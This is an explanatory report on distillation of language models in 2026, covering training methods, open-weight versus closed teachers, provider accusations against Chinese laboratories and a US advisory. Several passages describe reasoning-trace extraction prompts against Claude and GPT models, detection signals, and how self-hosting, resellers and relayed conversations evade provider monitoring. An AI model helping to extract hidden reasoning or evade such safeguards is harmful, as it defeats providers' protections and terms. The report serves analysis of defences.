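# Self-hosted open-weight teachers and the limits of provider-side detection of distillation

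## Distillation, open-weight models and what an API provider can see

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on data that another model, the teacher, has produced. Developers distil to make small, cheap versions of large models, to move a particular skill such as mathematics or coding into a weaker model, and to get more training data than any team of people could write.

*KDFP* (2026), a paper on the theory of distillation, traces the method to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 generated synthetic data from large models and trained small classifiers on it. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues recast it as training a student model to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible output. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, distinguishes this classic meaning from today's colloquial one, which is training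 a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies are now arguing over distillation in the colloquial sense.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private. Users reach these closed API models through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes requests and returns outputs from the company's own servers or a partner's. Companies that run such services have reported catching rivals who queried them in bulk to make training data. They could detect this because the requests passed through machines they control. An open-weight model is one whose owner publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that others can download and run it. A developer who runs one on hardware under its own control is self-hosting, and no company serving the model receives the prompts. A hosted open-weight model is an intermediate case, in which a third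 company runs the published weights on its servers and sells access.

### From a prompt to a training record

Suppose a developer wants a student that handles clock times better. The developer sends the teacher a prompt asking when a train will arrive if it leaves at 22:50 and travels for 3 hours 25 minutes. The teacher writes that three hours after 22:50 is 1:50 the next day and that 25 more minutes makes 2:15, then answers 2:15 in the morning. The steps before the answer are the reasoning trace. The developer stores the prompt as the input of a new training record, and the trace and answer as the text for the student to imitate. The right answer is easy to compute, so a short script can discard any record with a wrong one.

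The developer repeats this over many prompts. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling models that outsiders can only query, writes the result as a set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ the teacher's response. Training then adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimize −Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ), where q is the probability the student gives to the teacher's text. This makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such datasets usually contain around a million prompts, and that a long process of filtering and further training follows before the student comes near a leading model.

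A language model writes by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then drawing one, and stored text keeps only the token drawn. Suppose that at the start of a trace the teacher gives 0.6 to "Add", 0.3 to "Convert" and 0.1 to "Count", while the student gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the teacher draws "Add", training on the text pushes the student towards "Add" and away from both other words, although its probability for "Convert" already matched the teacher's. A developer with the full set of probabilities can instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p. Here it is 0.6 ln 3 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. The resulting update raises the student's score for "Add", lowers its score for "Count" and leaves its score for "Convert" unchanged.

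*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) notes that sampled tokens and full probabilities give the same training signal on average, but the estimate from full probabilities is far less noisy. In its experiments with Gemma and Qwen, two families of open-weight models, small, meaningless disagreements over common words such as "the" swamped the signal. On some tasks, the teacher also gave a wrong solution a higher likelihood than a right one on more than half the prompts. Full access to a teacher therefore provides a richer signal but does not always produce a better student.

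### What a teacher can supply

A developer can ask a teacher for several kinds of data, and closed APIs are much freer with some than with others.

- Final answers come back from any API. *KDFP* credits text-only methods with producing Alpaca and Vicuna, two early instruction-following models.
- Reasoning traces are what closed providers guard most. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, its users normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, but not the exact trace. Open-weight reasoning models show theirs to the user, as Lambert's newsletter notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*
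- Gradings are a teacher's scores for a student's attempts. They can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and they can also weed errors out of a dataset. A closed API returns them as ordinary text. How good the grader must be depends on the job: in an example from CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, any model can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether a whole codebase has survived conversion to another programming language takes a very capable one.
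- New tasks are problems for the student to practise on. Closed APIs return these too. Lambert thinks that good prompts are now often the hardest ingredient to get, especially those that come with a working environment for reinforcement learning.
- Agent trajectories record a model working through a job with tools: the commands it issued, what came back, what it tried next. A closed API normally returns the actions without the full reasoning between them.
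- Token probabilities, in the complete form that classic distillation uses, normally require the weights. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) calls methods that depend on them impractical for GPT-5 and for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, because outsiders cannot reach those models' internal states.

Researchers call distillation from text alone "black-box" and distillation from a model's internals "white-box". Having the weights also makes it easy to use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token. *SODA* describes one substitute for closed teachers, in which a second model learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and the student earns reward for responses that pass as the teacher's. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) addresses another problem with text-only training: the student can have trouble learning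 from a teacher whose phrasing is very different from its own. In its method, a frontier model rewrites the small student's own responses to web tasks.

Reasoning traces are harder to obtain from closed models because providers withhold them. OpenAI says it does so because a trace can contain information that the final answer omits. Lambert doubts that the data would be much use without the trace. Some customers have therefore tried to trick models into revealing their traces, or have asked for a plausible reconstruction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Providers have tightened their defences. OpenAI reports that in an internal automated test, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra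 with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If that improvement holds outside the test, developers who want traces have one more reason to use a model that displays them.

### Three ways to reach a teacher

CNAS sorts the clues that could reveal distillation into four groups: what the prompts ask for, who the account holder is, where on the network the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. Who has access to those clues depends on how the distiller accesses the teacher model.

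When a developer serves a closed model through its own API, it has nearly all the evidence a provider could use to detect distillation. Anthropic linked distillation campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata, other traces of infrastructure and, in one case, payment methods shared by several accounts. Prompts are useful as evidence mostly in bulk. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that every common distillation method also has benign uses. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but Anthropic became suspicious when it saw tens of thousands of variations on one across hundreds of accounts. A provider can also alter its outputs, for example by adding a statistical watermark that would be detectable in a student model trained on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized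 Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) notes that most such watermarks produce enough false positives that a suspect could plausibly deny distillation.

Even with closed models, the developer may see less when customers reach the model through another company. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service sends the request to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with model providers. Routing services such as OpenRouter send requests under their own credentials instead of the customer's and may split the traffic among several hosts. Grey-market resellers deliberately do something similar. In each case, some company still receives the prompt, because the model cannot respond without it.

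The second way is to query an open-weight model on a third company's servers. The large American cloud companies host models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. The host sees the prompts, outputs, account and payments, while the company that trained the model normally sees none of them. The host also has less reason to look for distillation. CNAS observes that a cloud company's strategy does not depend on any one model keeping its lead, and its privacy promises may limit what it can do with its logs.

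Self-hosting is the third way. Once the model is downloaded, prompts and outputs stay on machines the developer controls, with no provider account or per-request billing. The term "self-hosted" can mislead, because CNAS also applies it to routing software, such as LiteLLM, that a user installs locally. That software does not by itself hide who is asking, and if it forwards requests to a closed model, the model's host still receives every prompt. To avoid an outside host, the developer has to run the model itself locally.

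Whether the developer owns or rents the hardware makes some difference. A cloud provider that rents out bare machines knows who the customer is, how many machines they rent, for how long and at what price, and can see roughly how heavily they use them. It does not normally see the prompts. It could infer little from heavy use alone, because generating training data and answering a chatbot's users both consist of running a model. The provider physically controls the machines and could in principle look further, though contracts differ in what they allow.

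| Route to the teacher | Who, besides the user, holds prompts and outputs | Who holds account and payment records | What the model's developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, through its developer's API | The developer | The developer | Nearly everything |
| Closed model, through a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | Little or nothing |
| Open-weight model on a third company's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company | Normally nothing |
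| Open-weight model on rented machines | Normally nobody | The landlord, for the rental only | At most a download |
| Open-weight model on owned machines | Nobody | Nobody, beyond sellers of the hardware | At most a download |

One project can combine several routes. In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects), Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT API for an initial batch of data, trains a small specialised model on it, uses that model to process far more material, and trains a final model on the result. Lambert leaves open whether the final model counts as distilled from GPT. In such a case, OpenAI could see the initial batch but none of the later steps.

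### Permission and purpose

Distillation is routine, and the owners of teacher models permit much of it. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading laboratories regularly distil their own models. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under an open model's permissive licence as authorised. Sherry, in *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work*, reported in early 2025 that Meta had encouraged developers to distil its Llama models and that OpenAI itself sold a distillation tool, though only for small, task-specific models. The US government makes a similar distinction. In July 2026, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quoted Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation while "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" is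 unacceptable.

Providers object to distillation without permission. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Lambert writes that other closed providers have similar clauses but have seldom enforced them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's output or reasoning to build or improve a different model. CNAS defines it more narrowly, as unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction.

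"Capability-building" means running a model to make data that will improve another model, rather than to serve users. With closed models, capability-building and breaking the provider's terms often coincide, but not always. For example, a person in a blocked country who buys resold access to Claude for translation breaks the rules without doing any capability-building. With open-weight teachers, capability-building regularly breaks no terms. A developer trying to catch up with the leading companies may generate a very large dataset from a permissively licensed model without any violation. Whether this is allowed depends on the licence, and not every downloadable model has a permissive one.

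Permission to distil can also come indirectly. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed capabilities from an American closed model, others can freely distil from the model it releases. Lambert doubts the charge of "distillation washing", partly because the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If CNAS is right, the API provider might detect the original extraction but would not see the later copying.

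Whether developers could move most of their data generation to their own machines depends on how good a student an open-weight teacher can produce and whether they have computing power to spare. CNAS points out that querying American services frees Chinese developers' scarce chips for other work, an advantage they would lose by self-hosting. Known cases are a poor guide to how common each approach is. An API company can only report campaigns against services it has some view of, so its reports will feature closed models however common self-hosting is, and evidence of self-hosted distillation has to come from developers' own accounts of their training data. A fall in detections could mean that fewer developers are distilling, or that the same developers have switched to a teacher they can run themselves. The API company's logs would look much the same in both cases.

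## Reports of detected distillation by API providers and governments

Most of what outsiders know about distillation between rival companies comes from the companies that sold access to the teacher. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each made accusations in February 2026, and three US security agencies followed in September. They published large totals and some details of how their investigators recognised the activity. Those details are more useful than the totals for judging whether anyone could detect the same activity on a developer's own machines.

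### Anthropic's three disclosures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It attributed over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the public argument about distillation in early 2025.

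The three companies used Claude for different purposes. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use by AI agents. Moonshot's requests also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries. If DeepSeek used all 150,000 exchanges as text for a student model to imitate, they would amount to about a seventh of the million prompts that Lambert considers usual for a distillation dataset, but their value as grades is harder to estimate.

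Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic reported much larger figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, about nine times February's total for three companies. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly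 850 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds.

Moonshot's traffic in the same period looked different. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the responses as training data, instead of sending bulk queries. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that almost 300,000 customer requests went through a network of 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which is what an ordinary user might send.

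The ninefold rise since February could mean that Chinese developers distilled far more, that Anthropic got better at detecting distillation, or both. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the share it misses. The September report includes only the cases Anthropic considered "the most notable and novel" of those it had found, so it is not a complete count.

In the third disclosure, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic wrote that "early evidence suggests" its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic also said that the number of reasoning tokens extracted on its platform had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100 after it introduced new classifiers, programs that sort suspicious traffic from ordinary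 traffic. A tenfold fall is 90% and a hundredfold fall is 99%, so the two statements probably describe one measurement. Anthropic can only measure harvesting that it recognises, so the measured amount would also fall if some distillers' requests began to pass as ordinary use.

### Google and OpenAI

According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported that a single campaign had sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The campaign was smaller than the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

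In a February memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, treats the memo as corroboration of Anthropic's account because OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

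OpenAI gave more specific figures on 30 September, when it described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign began at low volume on 1 July. Over 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, investigators then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. OpenAI did not know whether one actor was behind all of it, but it attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot.

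The 16,000 requests were attempts that OpenAI said were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI gave no success rate, did not name the models and did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. At about four requests per user, hardly any account would have stood out by volume, so OpenAI had to recognise a pattern that many accounts shared.

On 20 November, OpenAI published a broader account of its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company had detected several campaigns during the year and acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, with a marked increase over the summer. The Spanish newspaper OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed some of the attempts to DeepSeek and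 to people with links to Moonshot. OpenAI's post also described an experiment in which exact reasoning traces gave a student model an advantage over summaries only under some conditions.

These totals cannot be added together because Anthropic counts exchanges, while OpenAI counts pattern-matching requests and accounts. Some of the traffic may also have been unrelated to training data, since Anthropic says resellers' networks carried other customers' unrelated requests alongside the distillers'.

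### The US government's advisory

*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports an accusation the White House made in April 2026. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

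The agencies are more specific than the companies about which models were trained on the data. They say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They link StepFun's use of Claude and GPT models to the coding and agent functions of its Step 4. They also say that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

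Anthropic's September report offers some support for the Moonshot claim. It says only one of its misuse cases involved Claude's Fable or Mythos models, and that case was distillation. This may be the same episode, but even if it is, that would not show that Kimi K3 learned from the data.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that it says DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The dates could fit if the agencies also mean later updates to DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 cannot have helped train the original R1. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes both "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which are two names for one Google model. The length of such a list is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a company distilled.

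The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence for anyone to download. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines or queried it through a hosting company, and the agencies do not explain how they learned of its use. The entry is also an odd fit for an advisory about unauthorised access, because a company that downloads GPT-oss-20b and trains on its outputs does not bypass any account restrictions.

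The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. Token counts from American servers, however large, cannot establish this on their own, because API companies cannot measure how much training data the Chinese companies obtained elsewhere, including from open-weight models and their own earlier models.

### Denials and the state of the evidence

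China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after its release. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September allegations.

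The ministry's point about neutrality does not answer the charge of unauthorised access and use, but outsiders have little evidence to check. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot. IBTimes UK noted that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to establish the later allegations about GPT-6 Astra, and that similar outputs alone do not prove that one company trained on another's responses.

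The accusations partly support one another. Anthropic and OpenAI both name Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. But the companies exchange indicators, so an attribution by one may rest partly on information from another. It is also unclear how much the agencies relied on the companies' records. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it supports export controls on chips and argues in its February post that distillation attacks strengthen the case for them.

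Some claims in these reports are better supported than others. API companies are in a good position to know that thousands of accounts sent similar requests, because they operate the servers. Identifying the company that controlled the accounts requires inference from records that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic's tracing of DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers would be strong evidence if it published the records. The evidence is weakest for the claim that extracted data was used to train a particular model, because an API company cannot see what happens to a response after it leaves its servers. Anthropic compared the timing of the campaign it attributed to MiniMax with MiniMax's public product roadmap, which makes a connection more likely but cannot show what went into the training set.

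### Signals that depend on selling access

The reports describe two kinds of evidence. Commercial signals (accounts, payments, IP addresses, request metadata and tips from other sellers) arise because someone sells access to the model. Content signals are in the prompts and responses. The table covers both kinds for an open-weight teacher hosted on a third company's servers and for one hosted on the developer's own.

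| Signal | Open-weight teacher on a third company's servers | Self-hosted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and groups of accounts | The host has them | None exist |
| Payments, and use compared with the price paid | The host has them | Nobody sells the output |
| IP addresses | The host has them | Requests stay on the developer's network |
| Request metadata | The host has it | Only in the developer's own logs |
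| Tips from other providers | Possible | No other provider has seen the work |
| High volume in a narrow area | The host could find it | In the developer's logs and dataset |
| Repeated prompt templates | The host could find them | In the developer's logs and dataset |
| Prompts that ask for hidden reasoning | Usually unnecessary | Usually unnecessary |
| Requests to grade answers | The host could find them | In the developer's logs and dataset |

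Commercial signals, such as the IP addresses and request metadata behind Anthropic's February attributions, were the main basis for naming companies. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and it matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Such evidence is available only when a provider sells access to a customer. A developer that runs its own teacher sends requests between its own machines. Its software may record which employee started a job, but that record belongs to the developer.

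Most of the indicators in the government advisory have no counterpart on private hardware. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists continuous use with no idle periods, odd ratios of subscription use to API use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Only continuous use has any counterpart, since a company that rents out machines could see that they are never idle. But continuous use is suspicious in a personal subscription because people sleep, whereas data centres normally run their processors all night.

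The agencies suggest that providers vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning or quietly direct suspected distillers to weaker models. These countermeasures also depend on a provider serving the model. When a developer runs the weights on its own machines, nobody else can alter the output.

When a project uses both closed models and a self-hosted teacher, tips from other providers could still expose its use of the closed models, but not how much of its data came from the self-hosted teacher.

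A company's published count of detected distillation excludes distillation that developers do on their own machines. If C is the amount of distillation through the company's API and d is the share it detects, the company reports d × C. That figure would be the same whether developers did no distillation on their own machines or ten times C. Better detection raises d and brings the figure closer to C, but it adds no information about self-hosted distillation.

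Anthropic's reported fall of 90 to 99% therefore does not show where the distillers went. The only reported move is to another closed model. According to IBTimes UK's summary of an article in The Information, a technology news site, people with direct knowledge said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra outputs to train their latest models. Sources in the coverage said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the claims when IBTimes UK published its article.

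If the account is accurate, it suggests that closed models are still needed as teachers, since two companies that lost much of their access to one went to some trouble to use another. It is weak evidence of how much data they generated with self-hosted models, because a simultaneous shift to their own machines would have been much harder for outsiders to notice.

### Signals in the prompts

Signals in the content of prompts do not depend on anyone buying API access. Anthropic named three hallmarks of a distillation attack: large volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that matches what is most useful for training. A developer who uses an open-weight teacher to train a student in one skill will probably produce the first two as well, because the dataset needs many varied examples of that skill and a template is the easiest way to make them.

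When a developer hosts the teacher itself, the evidence of distillation would be in the developer's logs, if it keeps any. Software for running models does not have to save every prompt. The training dataset is a more durable record, because the developer has to store prompts and responses to train on them. But the developer might filter out most of them first, so the dataset could be much smaller than the text the teacher generated.

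Anthropic built classifiers to detect prompts that draw out a model's hidden chain of thought, and OpenAI's July figures count only requests that matched an extraction pattern. A developer with an open-weight reasoning model seldom needs such prompts, because the model normally returns its reasoning trace with the answer to a plain mathematics problem. Even complete logs from a self-hosted cluster would therefore contain few extraction prompts, the most distinctive signal in the 2026 reports, however many reasoning traces the developer had collected.

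Grading requests should look the same when the teacher runs on private hardware. The teacher still receives a student's attempt, a rubric and an instruction to give a score. But developers also use models as judges to compare versions of a product or to check its answers before release, and the prompts for those jobs can be identical to the prompts that produce training rewards. The difference is whether a training program reads the scores, which the prompt doesn't show.

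### Open-weight models on another company's servers

A company that hosts an open-weight model has almost everything Anthropic had to detect distillation. If a customer sent 100,000 variations of a coding template to a DeepSeek model, the host could find the pattern with tools similar to those American laboratories have built.

A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model has much less reason to look for distillation, since a customer generating millions of training examples is good for its business. If the model's licence permits distillation, the customer hasn't wronged the model's owner either. Some hosts' own terms might restrict distillation, but enforcing them would take effort and bring the host little benefit.

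Permitted distillation is also common. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image-generation model into smaller, open-weight versions. A host that flagged every customer with repetitive, high-volume traffic would catch many businesses building small models for legitimate purposes, and others that run one application with fixed instructions. Toner (2026), in testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes a trade-off for American AI companies between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use. For a host of permissively licensed models, stricter checks would make the product harder to use without preventing any breach of the licence.

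Hosts help when the owner of a closed model asks. OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services, and it plans to give deployments on partners' servers the same protections as its own products. The agencies recommend more cooperation of this kind, with model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators comparing what they see. The owner of an open-weight model has already released the weights, so it would seldom have grounds to ask for this help.

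The agencies' countermeasures would also work poorly here. A host could quietly degrade its responses to a suspected distiller, but because the weights are public, the customer could check the quality by running the same prompts through another host or a sample of them on its own copy. If the responses were worse, it could switch hosts or download the model. A host that detected distillation would therefore have little power to stop it, although a government that required hosts to keep records might still learn something about its scale.

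Hosted open-weight models may also explain why the government's advisory names GPT-oss-20b, since an outside party could have found Moonshot's use of the model in a host's records. This is speculation, and the agencies may have relied on something else, such as Moonshot's own publications.

### How far the content pattern carries

Anthropic found that prompts in distillation campaigns by several companies differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. Much of the difference comes from the purpose of the work. A developer making training data for a student needs broad coverage of chosen skills, even when it hosts the teacher itself. If inspectors gained access to a developer's logs, the provider reports would give them a reasonable idea of where to start.

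Anyone applying Anthropic's detection methods to an AI developer's own machines would have to recalibrate them. Anthropic was comparing distillers with ordinary Claude customers, who write a few prompts about their own affairs or run an application. The other jobs on a developer's machines look more like data generation. Evaluating a new model, for instance, means sending it thousands of test questions in a fixed format. Suppose a classifier flags 95 of 100 data-generation jobs and 80 of 100 evaluation jobs on the same cluster. Only 95 of the 175 flagged jobs, or 54%, are data generation, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The real rates could be much better or worse, and the published reports don't provide them because they cover a different population.

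The reports are also subject to selection bias, because they describe patterns in the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI caught. Campaigns without those patterns are less likely to appear, so the reports will make bulk generation look more uniform than it is. A company could reduce this problem by planting varied test campaigns in its own traffic and publishing the share that its systems caught. OpenAI has done something similar by measuring how often automated attacks extract hidden reasoning. The success rate for reasoning from the request in progress fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in its latest models, but this test does not measure how many campaigns investigators miss.

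The live conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed to Claude are the hardest kind of distillation to detect from the content of prompts. Customers wrote the prompts, on whatever subjects they liked, and received the answers, and the exchanges also served as training examples. Nothing in the prompts themselves would have shown that they were being used to train another model, so Anthropic presumably needed commercial signals or the links between accounts to recognise the distillation.

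A developer can do the same without an outside provider by running a chatbot on a strong, downloaded open-weight teacher, saving the conversations and later training a smaller model on them. An inspector with complete logs would see a chatbot answering its users. To find out whether the developer was also building a dataset, the inspector would have to trace the saved conversations into the training system.

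## Developers' own accounts of open-weight teachers, and the share of known cases that used closed APIs

When a developer runs its own teacher, outsiders usually learn of it from the developer's account of its training or from an insider who talks to a reporter. Both happened between December 2025 and July 2026, at two American companies with plenty of money and hardware. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Meta was training a new model with the help of three open-weight models, and Thinking Machines Lab named an open-weight teacher on the day it released its first model.

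### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab to build models that customers can adapt to their own work. The company released Inkling under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 15 July 2026, according to Mynavi News' *元OpenAI CTO率いるThinking Machines、初のモデル公開 性能競争よりカスタマイズ重視* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's launch announcement, *Inkling* (2026), reports that the company pretrained the 975-billion-parameter model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Pretraining teaches a model general patterns from a very large body of material, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

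Thinking Machines began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to traeai's *Inkling* (2026), a copy of the company's announcement with drafting notes still in it. The company calls this stage a "bootstrap" that took "a small fraction of compute". Most of the compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million rollouts (individual attempts by the model at a task). Raschka, who writes technical notes on model architectures, gives the same account and takes the fraction to mean a share of post-training compute.

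Press reports differ on when Thinking Machines used the data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places it in the "final training phase", which is consistent with post-training, the last stage. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* places it in pretraining, which conflicts with the company's own description and is probably a mistake.

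The only share that Thinking Machines gave is "a small fraction of compute", which is a poor measure of how much Inkling depends on its teachers. If the bootstrap used a million examples, the size Lambert considers usual for a distillation dataset, with 5,000 tokens in each, it would have contained 5 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the pretraining data. There would have been about 30 reinforcement-learning rollouts for every bootstrap example. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally. If the bootstrap taught Inkling to write out its reasoning and call tools correctly, the later training depended on it.

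The benchmark results suggest that Inkling also learned a good deal after the bootstrap. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 63.8% for Inkling and 51.3% for Kimi K2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a command line. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, the scores are 54.3% and 50.7%. A student that only imitated Kimi K2.5 would be unlikely to beat it on both. The exact margins are less reliable, because Thinking Machines tested Inkling on Terminal-Bench with its own software and used developer-reported scores for some competing models.

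Other models may have contributed more to Inkling's training than the bootstrap data. During reinforcement learning, one automated grader checked Inkling's responses against a list of what a good answer should contain, and another searched the web to verify each factual claim. Under a broad definition of distillation, a model that supplies such grades is also a teacher. In its announcement, Thinking Machines did not identify the models behind the graders or the open-weight teachers other than Kimi K2.5.

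The company also did not state where the teachers ran. Raschka puts Kimi K2.5 at a trillion parameters, about the size of Inkling, so a company with the machines to train Inkling could have run Kimi K2.5. The company could also have bought the outputs from a hosting company or from Moonshot. Self-hosting is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the teachers had open weights.

The Indian Express reported that Thinking Machines Lab's next model would use fully self-contained post-training data. In November, the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) described a better pipeline for synthetic coding data and reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. If "self-contained" means that the company's own models now generate the data, no outside company would see the requests.

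### Meta and Avocado

On 10 December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Meta might keep the weights of a model codenamed Avocado private and sell access to it, a change from the open releases of its Llama models. According to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, Bloomberg's sources also said Meta was training Avocado using outside models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen.

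The Decoder does not say how much of Avocado's training used this material. Its account also leaves open how Meta used the outside models, which could have written examples, graded Avocado's answers or filtered its training data. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* later relayed a report that Avocado had finished pretraining but had not yet gone through post-training. So in December, Meta was either using the outside models on pretraining material or preparing data for a stage that had not begun.

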